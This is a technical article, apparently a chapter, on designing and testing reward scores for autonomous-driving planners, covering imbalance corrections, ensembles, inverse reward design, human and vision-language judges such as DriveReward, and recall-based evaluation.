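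Medical researchers have studied the same distortion because doctors use predicted risks to choose treatments. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* found that logistic regression models trained on rebalanced data strongly overestimated the risk of the rare outcome, and more so the rarer it was. They ranked patients by risk no better than models trained on the original data. Results for more flexible models vary. *Development of a Machine Learning-Based Predictive Model and Clinically Oriented Web Application* cites work by Welvaars and colleagues in which resampling improved ranking for some methods but often made them predict too many events.

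#### The correction for focal loss

Focal loss distorts probabilities too, even though it leaves the data unchanged. Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues (2020), in *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation*, proved that with two classes it pulls the best possible prediction towards 0.5. For an output q, the true probability is

p = h(q) / (h(q) + h(1 − q)), where h(v) = v / [(1 − v)^γ − γ(1 − v)^(γ−1) v log v]

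| Model output | True probability after training on half violations (actual rate 1 in 1,000) | True probability after focal loss, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01% | 0.26% |
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 0.9% | 99.7% |
| 0.99 | 9% | Over 99.99% |

For a trajectory with a true collision risk of 5 per cent, the ideal focal-loss model outputs about 25 per cent. In the van example, it would rule out passing at any true risk above 2.8 per cent.

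This correction is exact only for a model that has reached the minimum of the loss. When Charoenphakdee and colleagues tested it on image classifiers, it considerably improved the probabilities on photographs of house numbers, but made them worse for ordinarily trained networks on CIFAR-10, a smaller set of photographs of objects and animals. Large networks tend to become overconfident on small data sets, and focal loss had been cancelling some of that overconfidence. The developer should therefore check both corrected and uncorrected outputs against held-out data before choosing between them.

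### Continuous targets

Class weighting requires discrete classes, but some targets are continuous, such as progress or impact speed, and they have the same imbalance. Suppose a simulator produces 1,000 collisions, of which 900 happen at 1 m/s, 90 at 5 m/s and 10 at 12 m/s. If the model can't distinguish them, the prediction with the lowest squared error is the average, 1.47 m/s, which is far too low for the severe crashes.

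The simplest remedy is to weight each example by the inverse of how common its label is. Counting exact values doesn't work, because nearly every value occurs only once, so the developer estimates the density of labels with a smooth curve:

weight(y) = 1 / density(y)

Smoothing pools evidence across neighbouring values, so a crash at 11.8 m/s with nine others at similar speeds gets a lower weight than a crash with none.

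Weighting also distorts the prediction here. If the three speeds in the example are weighted equally, the best prediction rises from 1.47 to 6 m/s, although 90 per cent of the crashes happen at 1 m/s.

It is often better to divide the range into bins and predict the probability of each one. The developer can then weight the bins in training and undo the weights afterwards, as with yes-or-no labels. Bins also allow a better estimate of harm. If harm is proportional to the square of the speed, the expected harm depends on the average of the squared speeds, which is 4.6, while squaring the average speed gives only 2.2. A model that predicts only the average speed would therefore underestimate the expected harm by about half.

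Separating the question of whether a crash happens from how severe it is also helps:

expected harm = P(collision) × expected harm given a collision

The severity model trains only on collisions, so ordinary driving can't dominate its loss. It still needs examples of high-speed collisions, and it can't learn severity from a total score that gives every collision a 0.

### Removing ordinary data in stages

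Throwing away ordinary examples at random also balances the data, but it discards difficult safe cases along with easy ones. Bai and colleagues try to discard only the easy ones, in three stages:

1. A ranking model gives each sample a number r. It trains on pairs of one failure and one ordinary sample, with the loss −log σ(r_failure − r_ordinary). The developer then drops samples whose r is below a threshold that retains most failures.
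2. A classifier trains on all the failures and on the ordinary samples that the ranking model mistook for failures. One half of the network sees balanced data and uses focal loss, and the other half sees the remaining data in its natural proportions and uses cross-entropy.
3. Reinforcement learning adjusts the last layers of the classifier, using only episodes that end in a failure.

Bai and colleagues call the ranking stage unsupervised, but it needs to know which samples are failures.

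They tested the method on the simulated lunar lander and two-legged walker. The training data had 12,600 ordinary samples per failure for the lander and 15,600 for the walker. Recall is the share of failures that the model finds, and precision is the share of its alarms that are real. The paper gives precision only as curves, so the false alarms in the table assume that the test data had the same ratio of ordinary samples to failures as the training data.

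| Task and stage | Recall | Ordinary samples correctly dismissed | False alarms per failure found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lander, after stage 1 | 99.27% | 95.02% | 630 |
| Lander, after stage 2 | 99.13% | 98.41% | 200 |
| Lander, after stage 3 | 99.18% | 99.06% | 120 |
| Walker, after stage 1 | 87.60% | 79.35% | 3,700 |
| Walker, after stage 2 | 90.12% | 88.72% | 1,950 |
| Walker, after stage 3 | 93.09% | 91.66% | 1,400 |

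Each stage reduces false alarms while keeping recall about the same or raising it. But the final precision would be only about 0.8 per cent for the lander and 0.07 per cent for the walker, which is hard to reconcile with the claim of high precision. The reported area under the walker's ROC curve (recall plotted against the false-alarm rate) is 0.72, but any such curve that passes through the final result in the table must have an area of at least 0.85. The lower figure may describe only the difficult samples left after the first stage.

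Low precision would be a serious problem for a car that brakes at every alarm. At ten predictions a second, a model that correctly dismisses 99.06 per cent of ordinary moments still raises a false alarm about every 11 seconds. Low precision matters less when scoring thousands of candidates, because wrongly rejecting 1 per cent of the safe ones leaves plenty to choose from. Missed violations are more dangerous than false alarms in that case, since the planner may pick one.

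### What weighting can't add

A weight of 999 on red-light violations has no effect if the data contain none. If there are a few, weighting increases their influence on the model but adds no variety. For example, if the data contain ten collisions, all with parked white vans, a network trained on each one 999 times may learn to recognise those particular scenes. Bai and colleagues list this overfitting as a general weakness of oversampling.

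A standard formula for the effective number of examples shows how little information the weighted data contain:

n_eff = (Σwᵢ)² / Σwᵢ²

With 9,990 ordinary trajectories of weight 1 and ten violations of weight 999, n_eff is about 40. An average estimated from these 10,000 examples is about as precise as one estimated from 40 equally weighted examples, because the ten violations carry half of the total weight.

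Weighting also does not help the model find the exact boundary between safe driving and a violation, because it adds no examples close to that boundary. Liu and Feng note that doctors face the same difficulty with rare diseases, which are hard to detect without missing cases or raising many false alarms.

### Cases unlike any in training

A scorer could do fairly well without using the scene, by learning which trajectory shapes usually score highly. Rao and colleagues tested one of their scorers with and without its camera video on the same candidate trajectories. With the video, the average PDM score of the trajectories it chose was 4.4 points higher on initial proposals and 3.2 points higher on refined ones, so it did use the video. This doesn't show how it would respond to unfamiliar scenes.

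#### Ensembles

An ensemble is a group of models trained for the same task, usually with different starting parameters or different samples of the data. Their predictions tend to be similar in situations with many training examples and to differ more in situations with few, so a wide spread can be a sign that a case is unfamiliar.

Suppose five models trained only on safe passes score the path that clips the van at 0.95, 0.92, 0.88, 0.85 and 0.50. The average is 0.82, higher than the 0.79 for waiting, so a planner that uses the average would hit the van. But the standard deviation of those five scores is 0.16, while the models differ by only about 0.01 on waiting.

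The warning fails if all the models make the same mistake. In the earlier example, every recorded pass lay on one straight line, and any model that extended the line gave the collision 0.95. Five such models would agree perfectly. Agreement is therefore weak evidence of safety when the models share their data and design.

Hydra-MDP instead uses ensembles to raise the average score. A version that combines three image encoders reached a PDM score of 91.0, compared with 89.9 and 90.3 for versions with one encoder each. The contest entry then used a weighted sum of the sub-scores from all three versions. Averaging reduces random errors, but it can also hide a warning from one model. If two models give a path a collision sub-score of 0.99 and another gives it 0.5, the average is 0.83. Taking the lowest value for the gates would preserve the warning but cause more false alarms.

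#### Pessimistic scores

A pessimistic score subtracts a penalty for uncertainty:

pessimistic score = average − k × standard deviation

With k = 1, clipping the van falls to 0.66 and waiting to 0.78, so the planner waits.

The developer can also build pessimism into training by adding a loss term that lowers the predicted scores of randomly generated trajectories and raises those of recorded ones. The model then gives unfamiliar trajectories low scores unless the labels support higher ones. This is useful when a planner searches for the highest score, because the search otherwise tends to find the trajectories that the model overrates most.

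#### Inverse reward design

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced inverse reward design in 2017. It starts from the observation that people write a reward with certain situations in mind, so the reward is good evidence of what they want in those situations but poor evidence of what they want in others.

Let w̃ be the weights that the author wrote, w the weights that express what the author really wants, and M the situations the author considered. Bayes' rule gives

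P(w | w̃, M) ∝ P(w) × P(w̃ | w, M)

The last factor is high if a planner following w̃ in M would behave well according to w. The method assumes that authors test their rewards, at least mentally, and choose ones that lead to good behaviour.

In ordinary scenes, the car can stay on the road without hitting anything, so almost any penalty for leaving the drivable area leads to the same driving. The designer's choice of a gate for this violation therefore doesn't show whether driving onto an empty shoulder is nearly as bad as hitting someone or only slightly bad. Inverse reward design allows for both possibilities, while a planner that optimizes the formula as written treats leaving the road and hitting someone as equally bad.

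The result depends heavily on which situations the developer includes in M. The first PDM score did not account for traffic lights, although many of the benchmark's scenes contain them. If M includes all of those scenes, the method will infer that the score's author doesn't mind cars running red lights. M should contain only situations for which someone checked the resulting behaviour. Few developers keep a list of these.

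#### Swerving onto the shoulder

A car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) when a pallet falls off a lorry and lands 20 metres ahead. The oncoming lane is busy, but the hard shoulder is empty. If the car braked at 8 m/s², it would still hit the pallet at about 9 m/s. It could avoid the pallet by moving 2.5 metres sideways within a second, but this would require a sideways acceleration of at least 5 m/s², just above the benchmark's comfort limit.

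Swerving is clearly right if the road is dry and the shoulder really is empty. But if the map leaves the shoulder out of the drivable area, the swerve gets a PDM score of 0. The collision gate is 0.5 for a static object such as the pallet, so braking still earns a small score for progress and ranks above the swerve. If the developer replaces the PDM score with one that reflects harm, five models might score the swerve at 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, because their training data contains almost nothing like it, and all score braking at about 0.3.

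| Option | Average | Standard deviation | Pessimistic score, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van: wait | 0.79 | 0.01 | 0.78 |
| Van: pass too close and clip it | 0.82 | 0.16 | 0.66 |
| Pallet: brake and hit it | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.27 |
| Pallet: swerve onto the shoulder | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.20 |

If the car chooses actions by their average score, it correctly swerves around the pallet but hits the van, whereas with the pessimistic score it avoids the van but hits the pallet. Any k between about 0.2 and 0.75 would give the right action in both scenes, but with other numbers there might be no k that works for both.

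Inverse reward design has a similar problem. Suppose hitting the pallet has a penalty of 1, and the plausible penalties for driving onto the shoulder are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 1 and 1.5. The average is 0.68, so a planner that uses the average swerves. A planner that guards against the worst plausible penalty brakes and hits the pallet. But unlike with a plain ensemble, the developer can see why the system is uncertain. People can then decide, before the car is on the road, how bad it is to use the shoulder in an emergency.

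Fixed safety filters can also reject the swerve. Wang and colleagues' planner discards any trajectory that overlaps a detected obstacle or crosses the lane lines that bound the drivable area. Here it would discard both options and fall back on the trajectory with the highest predicted score, so the filter would not help and the outcome would depend on the scorer.

One possible compromise is to apply pessimism only when there is an acceptable familiar option. With a threshold of 0.5, the car waits behind the van because waiting scores 0.79. When braking scores only 0.3, the car compares the averages and swerves. This rule depends on the familiar option's low score being correct. If the model wrongly predicts that braking will end in a crash, perhaps because it learned from false collisions in replayed traffic, the car could swerve onto the shoulder unnecessarily.

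## Adding learned terms and human judgement to the rules

Many developers write rules for the violations they can define precisely, such as a car overlapping a van, and leave the rest to learning or human judgement. They do this because a formula can't easily express how much room a considerate driver leaves when passing a van, or when a stopped van justifies crossing a solid line.

### Filtering by rule and ranking by learning

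*Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues, 2022) describes DriveIRL, a planner from the automated-driving company Motional that divides the work between hand-written rules and a learned model. Software first generates 50 to 150 trajectories along the car's route, ranging from hard braking to moderate acceleration. A hand-written filter removes the unsafe ones. A network with about 88,700 parameters then scores the rest, and the car follows the highest-scoring trajectory.

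The filter assumes the car follows a candidate for one second and then brakes at 2.5 m/s², with jerk limited to 3.5 m/s³, while any moving vehicle ahead brakes at 3.5 m/s². It keeps the candidate only if the gap never falls below 1.5 metres. In the van example, the car is travelling at 5 m/s, 12 metres behind the van. If the car held its speed for that first second, it would stop about 30 centimetres from the van, so the filter removes that candidate. If the car braked gently during that second and then braked at the filter's firmer rate, it would stop about 4.5 metres from the van, so the filter keeps that candidate.

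This check needs no examples of collisions. The network only has to learn how people choose among the remaining options. It learns this from recordings made in Las Vegas, using the maximum-entropy method. Phan-Minh and colleagues tested the planner on 3,000 scenarios with replayed traffic.

| Planner | Collision rate | Tailgating rate | Progress score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned score with filter | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.971 |
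| Learned score alone | 0.3% | 1.7% | 0.986 |
| Standard car-following rule | 0.5% | 1.9% | 0.987 |
| Constant speed | 16.1% | 16.6% | 0.902 |

The filter seems to prevent about two thirds of the collisions with a small loss of progress, although 0.1 per cent of 3,000 scenarios is only about three. The learned score does well even without the filter, but it also relies on hand-written safety calculations, such as the time to collision. Leaving out that input raised the collision rate from 0.1 to 5.5 per cent in a smaller test.

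Rules also help choose the training examples. Training treats the generated trajectory closest to the human one as the driver's choice. When Phan-Minh and colleagues made this match without first removing possibly unsafe trajectories, the collision rate was 3.6 per cent.

They also drove the car on the Las Vegas Strip. Without the filter, it drove itself for 8.8 of 11 miles, and the safety driver intervened twice because of undesired behaviour. With the filter, it drove itself for 6.9 of 8.5 miles with no such interventions. If the filter made no difference, there would still be about a 21 per cent chance of no such interventions in 6.9 miles, so the road test is weak evidence about the filter's effect.

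DriveIRL would probably wait behind the stopped van until it moved, because its trajectories all return to the route's lane and its training data left out lane changes. Motional's later *TreeIRL* (2025) combines inverse reinforcement learning with tree search, which explores branching sequences of actions. Motional has also tested that system on the road. Other planners, including the one by Wang and colleagues, have kept a safety filter alongside a learned score.

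### Imitation with a simple written reward

Waymo's *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022) uses the written rule during training instead of as a filter. Its method, BC-SAC, trains the planner to increase

Q(s, a) + λ log π(a* | s)

where Q is a network's estimate of the future return from action a in situation s, π(a* | s) is the probability that the planner assigns to the human driver's action a*, and λ sets the weight of imitation. In familiar situations, the human recordings guide the planner. In unusual ones, where there is little to imitate, the reward matters more.

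The reward has only two terms, one for the distance to the nearest vehicle and one for the distance to the road edge. Both include a one-metre margin by default, so passing a van with 80 centimetres to spare should reduce the reward slightly, and clipping it should reduce the reward more. The planner has to learn everything else from people, including how to behave at traffic lights.

The training data came from more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco. A separate classifier, trained on about 86,000 human-labelled examples, picked out situations where an existing planner was likely to have a collision or near miss. The table shows results for planners trained on the most difficult 10 per cent of the data. A failure is any collision or departure from the road.

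| Training method | Failures, hardest 1% of scenes | Failures, all scenes | Distance covered relative to human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of recorded actions | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Imitation in closed loop | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Reward only | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Imitation and reward (BC-SAC) | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

On the hardest scenes, BC-SAC failed 38 per cent less often than the better imitation method and 40 per cent less often than training on the reward alone. Across all scenes, it was no better than closed-loop imitation. These results fit the idea that a written reward helps most where demonstrations are scarce. BC-SAC also made less progress than imitation, but adding a small reward for progress recovered much of the loss without a major effect on safety.

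The researchers also sorted 40 failures of each planner by cause.

| Cause | Closed-loop imitation | BC-SAC |
|---|---|---|
| Clipping an object at the side | 16 | 8 |
| Leaving the road | 8 | 2 |
| Driving into another vehicle | 8 | 7 |
| Wrong lane or bad merge, ending in a collision | 0 | 7 |
| Red-light violation, ending in a collision | 2 | 1 |
| Hit by replayed traffic that didn't react | 6 | 15 |

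Clipping objects and leaving the road, which the reward penalises directly, make up a much smaller share of BC-SAC's failures, while lane errors, for which the reward has no term, make up a larger share. The count includes red-light violations only if they ended in a collision, so it would leave out a planner's red-light violations if it often ran red lights without colliding.

Later work has kept the combination but often trains in two stages, first by imitation and then with a more detailed score. *Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a planner called EMPlan this way. EMPlan's score combines similarity to human driving with the PDM sub-scores, in the same logarithmic form as Hydra-MDP's.

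In the second stage, EMPlan takes the quarter of its candidates closest to the human path and uses the score to sort them into desirable, intermediate and undesirable. If the recorded driver passed the van, the path that clips it would probably be among these candidates, giving the planner a bad example that is hard to tell from a good one. The method counts as preference learning, although the preferences come from a formula rather than from people comparing trajectories.

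### What comparisons can measure

When people do compare trajectories, developers usually turn their choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each trajectory a score r and assumes that a rater prefers A to B with probability

P(A preferred to B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B))

This is the maximum-entropy formula with two alternatives and a rater choosing instead of the driver. The predicted preference depends only on the difference in reward, d = r_A − r_B. If 75 of 100 raters prefer passing the van to waiting behind it, the best estimate of d is ln(75/25), or about 1.1.

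Now suppose that all 100 raters prefer waiting to clipping the van. The probability of that result is (1/(1 + e^(−d)))^100, which keeps rising as d grows, so d has no finite best estimate, as with the penalties inferred from careful drivers. The votes do provide a lower limit, because a unanimous result would have had less than a 5 per cent chance if d were below 3.5.

| Unanimous votes against clipping the van | Lower limit for d | Compared with the difference between passing and waiting |
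|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.5 | 3.2 times |
| 10,000 | 8.1 | 7.4 times |
| 1,000,000 | 12.7 | 11.6 times |

It would take about 10⁴⁸ votes to show in this way that the difference is at least 100 times as large. So even when people agree completely that a crash is worse, the developer learns almost nothing from their votes about how large the penalty should be. If one rater in 100 clicks the wrong button, d comes out at 4.6, which only reflects how often raters make mistakes.

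Questions about risk would give more information. Suppose people consider waiting behind the van as good as trying to pass it with a 1 in 1,000 chance of clipping it. If waiting is worth 0.79 and a successful pass is worth 1, as under the PDM score, clipping the van must be worth c, where

0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × c = 0.79

This gives c = −209, whereas the PDM score assigns it 0. Small probabilities are hard to judge, so the developer should check such answers against crash costs.

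### Human judgements in driving data

Published driving data sets contain thousands of human judgements, but few of them clearly concern serious infractions.

| Source | Number of judgements | Who judged | What they show about serious infractions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 1,437 public ratings, three for each of 479 segments | Trained raters at Waymo | The ratings don't separate them from combinations of minor faults |
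| *DriveJudge* | 10,732 labelled segments, cut into 33,577 two-second windows | Human annotators | 15.3% of windows are failures, including poor comfort or progress |
| *DriveCritic* | 862 pairs in the filtered test set | GPT-4, with human verification | The sub-scores given to the judging model cover only progress and lane keeping |

#### Waymo's ratings

For each critical moment, a prediction model generates up to 64 trajectories, software selects a varied set of usually fewer than 12, and a rater picks three. Each of the three starts with 10 points and loses two for a violation of safety or traffic law or for reacting too late, and one for unnecessary braking or inefficiency. Raters can deduct more when a trajectory has several faults.

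A car that runs a red light but does nothing else wrong would therefore get 8, the same as a car that brakes unnecessarily and makes poor progress. Waymo regards 6 as the minimum for a safe and feasible trajectory. We can't tell from the ratings alone how many trajectories contain a serious infraction.

Waymo scores a new trajectory by comparing it with the three rated ones at three and five seconds. If the new trajectory is close enough to a rated one, it receives that trajectory's full rating. Beyond that, the rating falls quickly with distance. Waymo takes the highest result at each time, and the final score is the average of the two, with a minimum of 4.

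At 5 m/s, "close enough" means within 0.69 metres sideways after three seconds and 1.24 metres after five. Suppose a rater gave the pass a 10. The path that clips the van runs one metre to the side of the pass, so it gets 3.5 at three seconds and 10 at five seconds, or about 6.8 on average. Rating the clipping path 0 wouldn't lower this, because only the highest result counts. If waiting wasn't among the three rated trajectories, a car that waited would get 4. Even if the human ratings are sensible, the method still uses distance to extend them to other trajectories.

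Researchers nevertheless train planners on this score. Xu and colleagues list scores of 7.99 for Poutine, which used it as a reward, and 7.56 for AutoVLA, which used distance from the recorded path instead. The two planners were also trained on different data, so the reward may not explain the gap. *VL-DPO* (2026) uses the human ratings only for testing. It uses a vision-language model to choose among a planner's trajectories, then fine-tunes the planner on those choices.

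#### Mistakes and indirect signals

Human labels can also miss dangers. *Offline Reinforcement Learning using Human-Aligned Reward Labeling for Autonomous Emergency Braking* (Asodia, Dagda and colleagues, 2025) defines a reward whose safety term grows with the square of the car's speed divided by its distance from a pedestrian. Software switches that term on when it finds enough signs of risk in the camera image, such as a pedestrian on the road or a crossing hidden by traffic.

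They compared the resulting labels with a human annotator's labels for recordings from Audi. The two sets differed moderately, and the software flagged some unsafe moments that the annotator had missed. The comparison doesn't show how much two human annotators would have disagreed.

Zhuang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control*, recorded the brain activity of 20 people in a driving simulator instead of asking them for judgements. The recordings included moments when the vehicle ahead braked suddenly. A network then learned to predict from images whether a scene would cause a strong brain response, and the planner's reward falls when the network predicts one.

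Zhuang and colleagues report that this improved collision avoidance. But the response measures surprise or mental effort more directly than danger, so a harmless surprise could also trigger it. Their reward keeps a separate, hand-written penalty for collisions.

### Vision-language models as judges

A vision-language model may recognise that a van is parked, or that a worker is directing traffic, without a rule for either. It is less reliable at measuring a gap of 20 centimetres. *DriveJudge* therefore uses the model to select which rules apply and formulas to take the measurements.

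The model sees camera images and a map of the scene from above. For each of seven rules m, it predicts a relevance g_m between 0 and 1. If s_m is the rule's result and w_m its weight, the final score is

S = Σ g_m w_m s_m / Σ g_m w_m

In the van example, the model could switch off the rules for lane keeping and driving direction. A slow pass would then score 1, instead of the extended PDM score of 0.44 it had if the recorded driver waited. The researchers used their annotators' judgements to train the model. If people considered the driving reasonable but a rule gave it a low score, they marked that rule as irrelevant to the scene.

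DriveJudge scored a reasonable window higher than a failure in 79 per cent of cases, compared with 58 per cent for the extended PDM score and about 49 per cent for GPT-5.4 without special training. Among trained models, one that chose among rules reached 78 per cent and one that predicted the score directly reached 69 per cent, which supports having the model choose the rules. However, the test puts the extended PDM score at a disadvantage, because the researchers deliberately collected scenes in which human drivers do badly under its rules.

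The formula is weak on serious infractions because it averages the rules and contains no gates. If all seven rules were relevant and had equal weights, a trajectory that failed only the collision and time-to-collision rules would still score 5/7, or 0.71.

The model can also switch off the collision rule, and training encourages this wherever the rule reported a collision but people found the driving reasonable. With careful drivers, most such reports are probably annotation errors, so the model has few real collisions to learn from. A developer could let the model switch off the lane-keeping and comfort rules but keep the collision rule as a permanent gate.

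Huang and colleagues use vision-language models only while training the planner, because these models take 0.5 to 2 seconds to respond and a car needs a new command every 20 to 100 milliseconds. During training, a model called CLIP, which measures how well an image matches a text, compares a view from above with descriptions of safe and dangerous driving. A larger model runs only when a small detector finds something potentially critical, such as a pedestrian. This keeps the computation manageable, but if the detector misses the pedestrian, the larger model never processes the scene.

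### DriveReward

The reward model DriveReward combines rule-based labels with a vision-language model's judgement. Chen and colleagues built its training data from NAVSIM scenes. For each scene, they collected the human trajectory, stored trajectories that suited the car's current motion, and a planner's proposals. Most of these trajectories are counterfactual, and they include collisions and departures from the road that the human drivers avoided. The paper gives the data set's size as 200,000 samples in one place and 300,000 in another.

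NAVSIM's formulas provide the five PDM sub-scores. A sixth label, command following, is 1 if the trajectory ends within a set lateral distance of the human trajectory and 0 otherwise. With this label, a car that drives safely but misses its turn scores 0. About 30 per cent of the trajectories score 0.

The last label, legality, covers red lights and solid lines and comes from Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a large vision-language model. To help the model, software draws the trajectory on the front camera image and marks any collision or departure from the road. The model also writes an explanation of the scores. Legality violations remain fairly rare in the finished data, so adding counterfactual trajectories helped less with red lights than with collisions.

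DriveReward itself takes the unmarked front camera image as input and writes out its reasoning before giving the scores. Its training includes an additional target, taken from a model of three-dimensional geometry, that is meant to improve its spatial understanding.

#### Benchmark results

Chen and colleagues tested the model on 5,000 samples from NAVSIM's test set. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, except for progress, where it gives the average error on a scale from 0 to 1.

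| Model | Collision | Legality | Drivable area | Command | Progress error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3, 2B | 29.6 | 67.5 | 61.4 | 67.2 | 0.62 |
| InternVL3, 8B | 64.2 | 69.3 | 63.7 | 64.2 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3, 4B | 60.5 | 59.3 | 63.9 | 63.8 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3, 8B | 58.8 | 73.8 | 62.4 | 71.4 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3.5, 2B | 30.3 | 80.6 | 59.3 | 74.4 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3.5, 4B | 59.9 | 78.8 | 61.5 | 80.1 | 0.60 |
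| InternVL3, 1B, trained on this data | 72.2 | 92.2 | 75.6 | 95.5 | 0.34 |
| DriveReward, 1B | 80.6 | 97.6 | 81.2 | 99.9 | 0.23 |

Training on the right data matters more than size here. The written reasoning also helps, since accuracy on collisions falls to 71.3 per cent without it. DriveReward still gets almost one in five collision judgements wrong.

The 97.6 per cent for legality measures how often DriveReward agrees with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which supplied the answers counted as correct. If the large model overlooks a distant red light, DriveReward is marked correct for overlooking it too. The untrained models with the highest legality scores are two smaller members of the same Qwen3.5 family, perhaps because they make similar mistakes to the large model. Violations are also rare, so a model that always answered "legal" would score well.

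#### Reinforcement learning with the learned score

Chen and colleagues then used different rewards to improve a planner with eight billion parameters. They tested it on Bench2Drive, whose simulated images were not used in DriveReward's reward training.

| Training | Driving score | Routes completed successfully | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 40.2 | 14.5% | 42.9 |
| With the PDM score predicted by DriveReward | 51.4 | 20.8% | 19.2 |
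| With the rule-based PDM score | 55.0 | 25.0% | 14.8 |
| With the rule-based PDM score and learned command and legality scores | 57.1 | 27.2% | 11.4 |

The learned score, which had no access to the simulator's exact positions, achieved about three quarters of the rule-based score's improvement. On NAVSIM it achieved about half, raising the PDM score of a planner of the same size from 85.6 to 86.8. The rule-based score raised it to 87.9, and using both raised it to 88.4.

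The advantage of the combined reward is less certain. Bench2Drive has 220 routes, so the difference between 25.0 and 27.2 per cent amounts to about five routes, which could easily be due to chance. Chen and colleagues also added the command and legality scores together, so even a real gain might come entirely from following the route better.

Their formula for the combined reward is

NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C + 2·CF + 2·LG)/16

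where CF is command following and LG is legality. Legality is part of the average here and has no power to set the score to zero. A car that runs a red light and does everything else perfectly scores 14/16, or 0.875. Suppose another car stops at the light and so makes only half of the progress that the benchmark considers possible. It scores 13.5/16, or 0.84. With these weights, running the light pays whenever stopping would cost more than 40 per cent of the possible progress. Making legality a gate would fix this, but then every false alarm from the vision-language model would reduce a good trajectory's score to zero.

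#### Choosing among a planner's trajectories

DriveReward was less useful for choosing among four trajectories from AdaThinkDrive, another planner.

| Choice | Collision | Drivable area | Progress | PDM score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's usual output | 98.4 | 97.8 | 84.4 | 90.3 |
| Highest score from DriveReward | 98.0 | 97.5 | 87.1 | 90.5 |
| Best of the four | 99.1 | 98.8 | 87.9 | 93.0 |

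Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the gain of 0.2 points is marginal. The sub-scores are more worrying than the total, because all of the gain came from progress, while collisions and departures from the road became slightly more common. A scorer with 81 per cent accuracy on collisions can help train a planner, since many of its errors average out, but it is unreliable on the few close calls among four mostly good trajectories.

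### Scoring without maps or annotations

The main argument for a fully learned score is that it could evaluate driving recordings that the PDM formula can't. The formula requires an accurate map and measured positions of other road users, and most recordings have neither. A model that needs only a camera image, the car's speed and a trajectory could score all of these recordings. It could also respond to things that no annotation covers, such as the flock of birds in Waymo's data. DriveReward's results on Bench2Drive show that such a score can remain useful on unfamiliar images.

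But training DriveReward still required maps and annotations, because its collision and drivable-area labels came from NAVSIM's formulas. A developer who uses it in a country with different road markings would have to annotate some local scenes to check whether it still works.

Mistakes in a learned score are also harder to repair than mistakes in a rule. When Sisask and colleagues' planner drove around the end of a red line, they could find the gap in the rule and propose a correction. If a planner finds a trajectory that a learned score overrates, the developer may need many new examples to correct the score and can't be sure that no similar errors remain.

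These experiments give little reason to replace the formula for collisions and road edges when exact positions are available, as in a simulator. When they aren't, the developer could annotate a small sample, including some deliberately bad trajectories, and compare the learned score with the formula on that sample before training a planner on the remaining recordings.

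## Testing a score on the cases that matter

Suppose a developer tests two reward models on 10,000 annotated trajectories, of which 100 break a rule. The first model never flags a violation, so it makes 100 errors and its accuracy is 99 per cent. The second misses one violation and wrongly flags 99 safe trajectories. It also makes 100 errors, so its accuracy is the same, but only the second model is useful for avoiding crashes.

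### Recall and precision for each type of infraction

The difference shows in recall (the share of violations caught) and precision (the share of alarms that correspond to real violations). The first model has a recall of zero, while the second has a recall of 99 per cent and a precision of 50 per cent.

A developer should require both high recall and few false alarms, because either is easy to achieve alone. A model that flags every trajectory has perfect recall, but a planner can't use it to tell a safe pass from a collision. Liu and Feng require the same of hazard-detection software, because a missed hazard can be fatal and too many false alarms make the car overcautious.

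Both measures also need to be calculated separately for each type of infraction. If a test set contains 900 departures from the road, 80 collisions and 20 red-light violations, a model that misses every red-light violation and nothing else has an overall recall of 98 per cent. Chen and colleagues report accuracy for each rule in DriveReward's benchmark, but recall can't be calculated from accuracy alone.

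Precision depends on how common violations are in the test set. The second model flags 1 per cent of safe trajectories. In a test set where half the trajectories are violations, its precision would be 99 per cent instead of 50. The developer should therefore measure precision on the mix of trajectories that the planner proposes.

Testing a score also requires a rule for when it counts as catching a violation. A fixed threshold such as 0.5 is simple, but it can hide the errors that matter. If waiting behind the stopped van scores 0.40 and clipping it scores 0.45, the violation counts as caught because it is below the threshold, yet a planner that drives the top-scored candidate still hits the van. For such a planner, it is better to count a violation as missed whenever it scores higher than the highest-scoring safe candidate in the same scene.

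#### How many violations the test needs

A model with a recall of 99 per cent has a 0.99ⁿ chance of catching all of n independent violations. This chance first falls below 5 per cent at n = 299. If a developer tests a model on 299 independent violations of one type and the model catches all of them, the developer can therefore claim a recall of at least 99 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. The rule of three gives almost the same number, 300.

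Each miss increases the number of violations the developer needs in the test, to 473 with one miss and 628 with two. The model's true recall also has to be considerably higher than the claimed recall for the model to have a good chance of passing. A model with a true recall of 99.9 per cent still misses at least one of 299 violations about a quarter of the time.

These numbers apply to each type of violation separately, and the violations should come from different scenes. Shifting one path past one van by a centimetre at a time gives hundreds of collisions but tests little more than one situation. Red-light violations are the hardest to collect. If 0.2 per cent of a planner's candidates run a red light, finding 299 violations takes about 150,000 candidates. Constructing red-light violations is quicker, but the measured recall then applies only to violations like the constructed ones.

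### Why choosing the highest score finds the errors

A planner sorts candidate trajectories by score, which moves the overrated ones to the top. A recall of 95 per cent is therefore less reassuring for the trajectory the planner picks than for one drawn at random.

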